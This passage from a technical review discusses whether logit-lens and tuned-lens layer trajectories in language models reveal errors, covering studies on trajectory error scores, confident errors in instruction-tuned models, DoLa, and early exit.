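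A trajectory can look more informative than the final output just because it contains more numbers. *What do your logits know?* controlled for this in its vision-language models by comparing the tuned-lens trajectories of "yes" and "no", which have two numbers per layer, with the same total number of top final logits. For Qwen3-VL, a simple probe identified the colour of the object in question 62 per cent of the time from the trajectories and 85 per cent of the time from the top final logits. From the final "yes" and "no" logits alone, it was right 14 per cent of the time, close to guessing. The trajectories were somewhat better for details of the background. These tests concern the contents of the image, not whether the answer was right, but studies of confidence need the same control.

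### Can the shape show that an answer is wrong?

Rathi's trajectory score for predicting errors can't be calculated without already knowing the correct next token. It combines how steadily that token's rank improves, how early it enters the top 100 and how many layers it spends in the top ten. Rathi reports that the score predicts errors better than the model's final confidence, with an AUROC of 0.815 compared with 0.778. But the correct token's final rank alone would identify every exact match, so 0.815 is unimpressive. When the model's final confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6, the trajectory score did much worse than the confidence itself (0.60 compared with 0.84).

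A usable score has to follow the model's own answer. Kim and colleagues found a weak but consistent link between late-settling answers and errors. The correlation was positive in 81 of 85 combinations of model and dataset, and it reached 0.48 on SciQ for two models. In two of the five models, wrong answers settled especially late, compared with right ones, on the tasks where the model was most accurate. The trajectory may therefore become more useful as models improve, but the larger models in the study showed no significant trend like this.

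In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison between right and wrong answers, using only those to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Any difference in shape would then give information beyond the final confidence. They found no difference in the average logit-lens trajectories of Mistral-7B. In both groups, the top token's lead stayed near zero through the first 85 per cent of the network and then grew rapidly, and the answer settled between layers 27 and 31 of 32. Averages can hide differences between single answers, but this result suggests that the shape alone is unlikely to reveal confident errors.

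### How often do late layers harm an answer?

Those confident errors also show that late layers can do harm without overturning a right answer. On more than 22,000 factual questions, instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions. The correct token ranked first in only about 4 per cent of the confident errors that Huang and colleagues examined, and below 50th in more than 35 per cent. They call this "suppression", but a poor rank doesn't show that the token had ever ranked well. Using linear probes, they also found no sign of the correct answer in the middle layers, so the late layers seem to have turned a vague guess into a confident one.

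If so, contrasting layers can recover little. On 4,422 questions, DoLa reduced the confident errors of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 324 to 297 (8.3 per cent) and kept 97.1 per cent of the correct answers. This was the largest reduction among the five methods that Huang and colleagues tried, which included asking the model to check itself and taking a vote among ten answers. But if the model had answered about half of the questions correctly without DoLa, it would have lost roughly 64 correct answers with DoLa while removing 27 confident errors.

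In Balogh's counts for GPT-2 Small on ordinary text, 8 per cent of tokens were correct at an earlier layer but wrong in the output. Early exit could therefore add at most eight percentage points of accuracy, even with a perfect rule for choosing the layer. Stopping at the same earlier layer every time would lower accuracy, because accuracy rose at every layer.

Late layers therefore help more often than they harm on ordinary text, at least in that model, and the clearest gains from stopping early come from prompts with false examples. In Halawi and colleagues' figures for GPT-J, removing the late layers gains about ten points on prompts with false examples and loses 1.5 on prompts with correct ones, so it helps overall only if more than about one prompt in eight has false examples. Removing the layers only for those prompts would work better still, but confidence at the middle layers is only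 a rough guide to which prompts they are.
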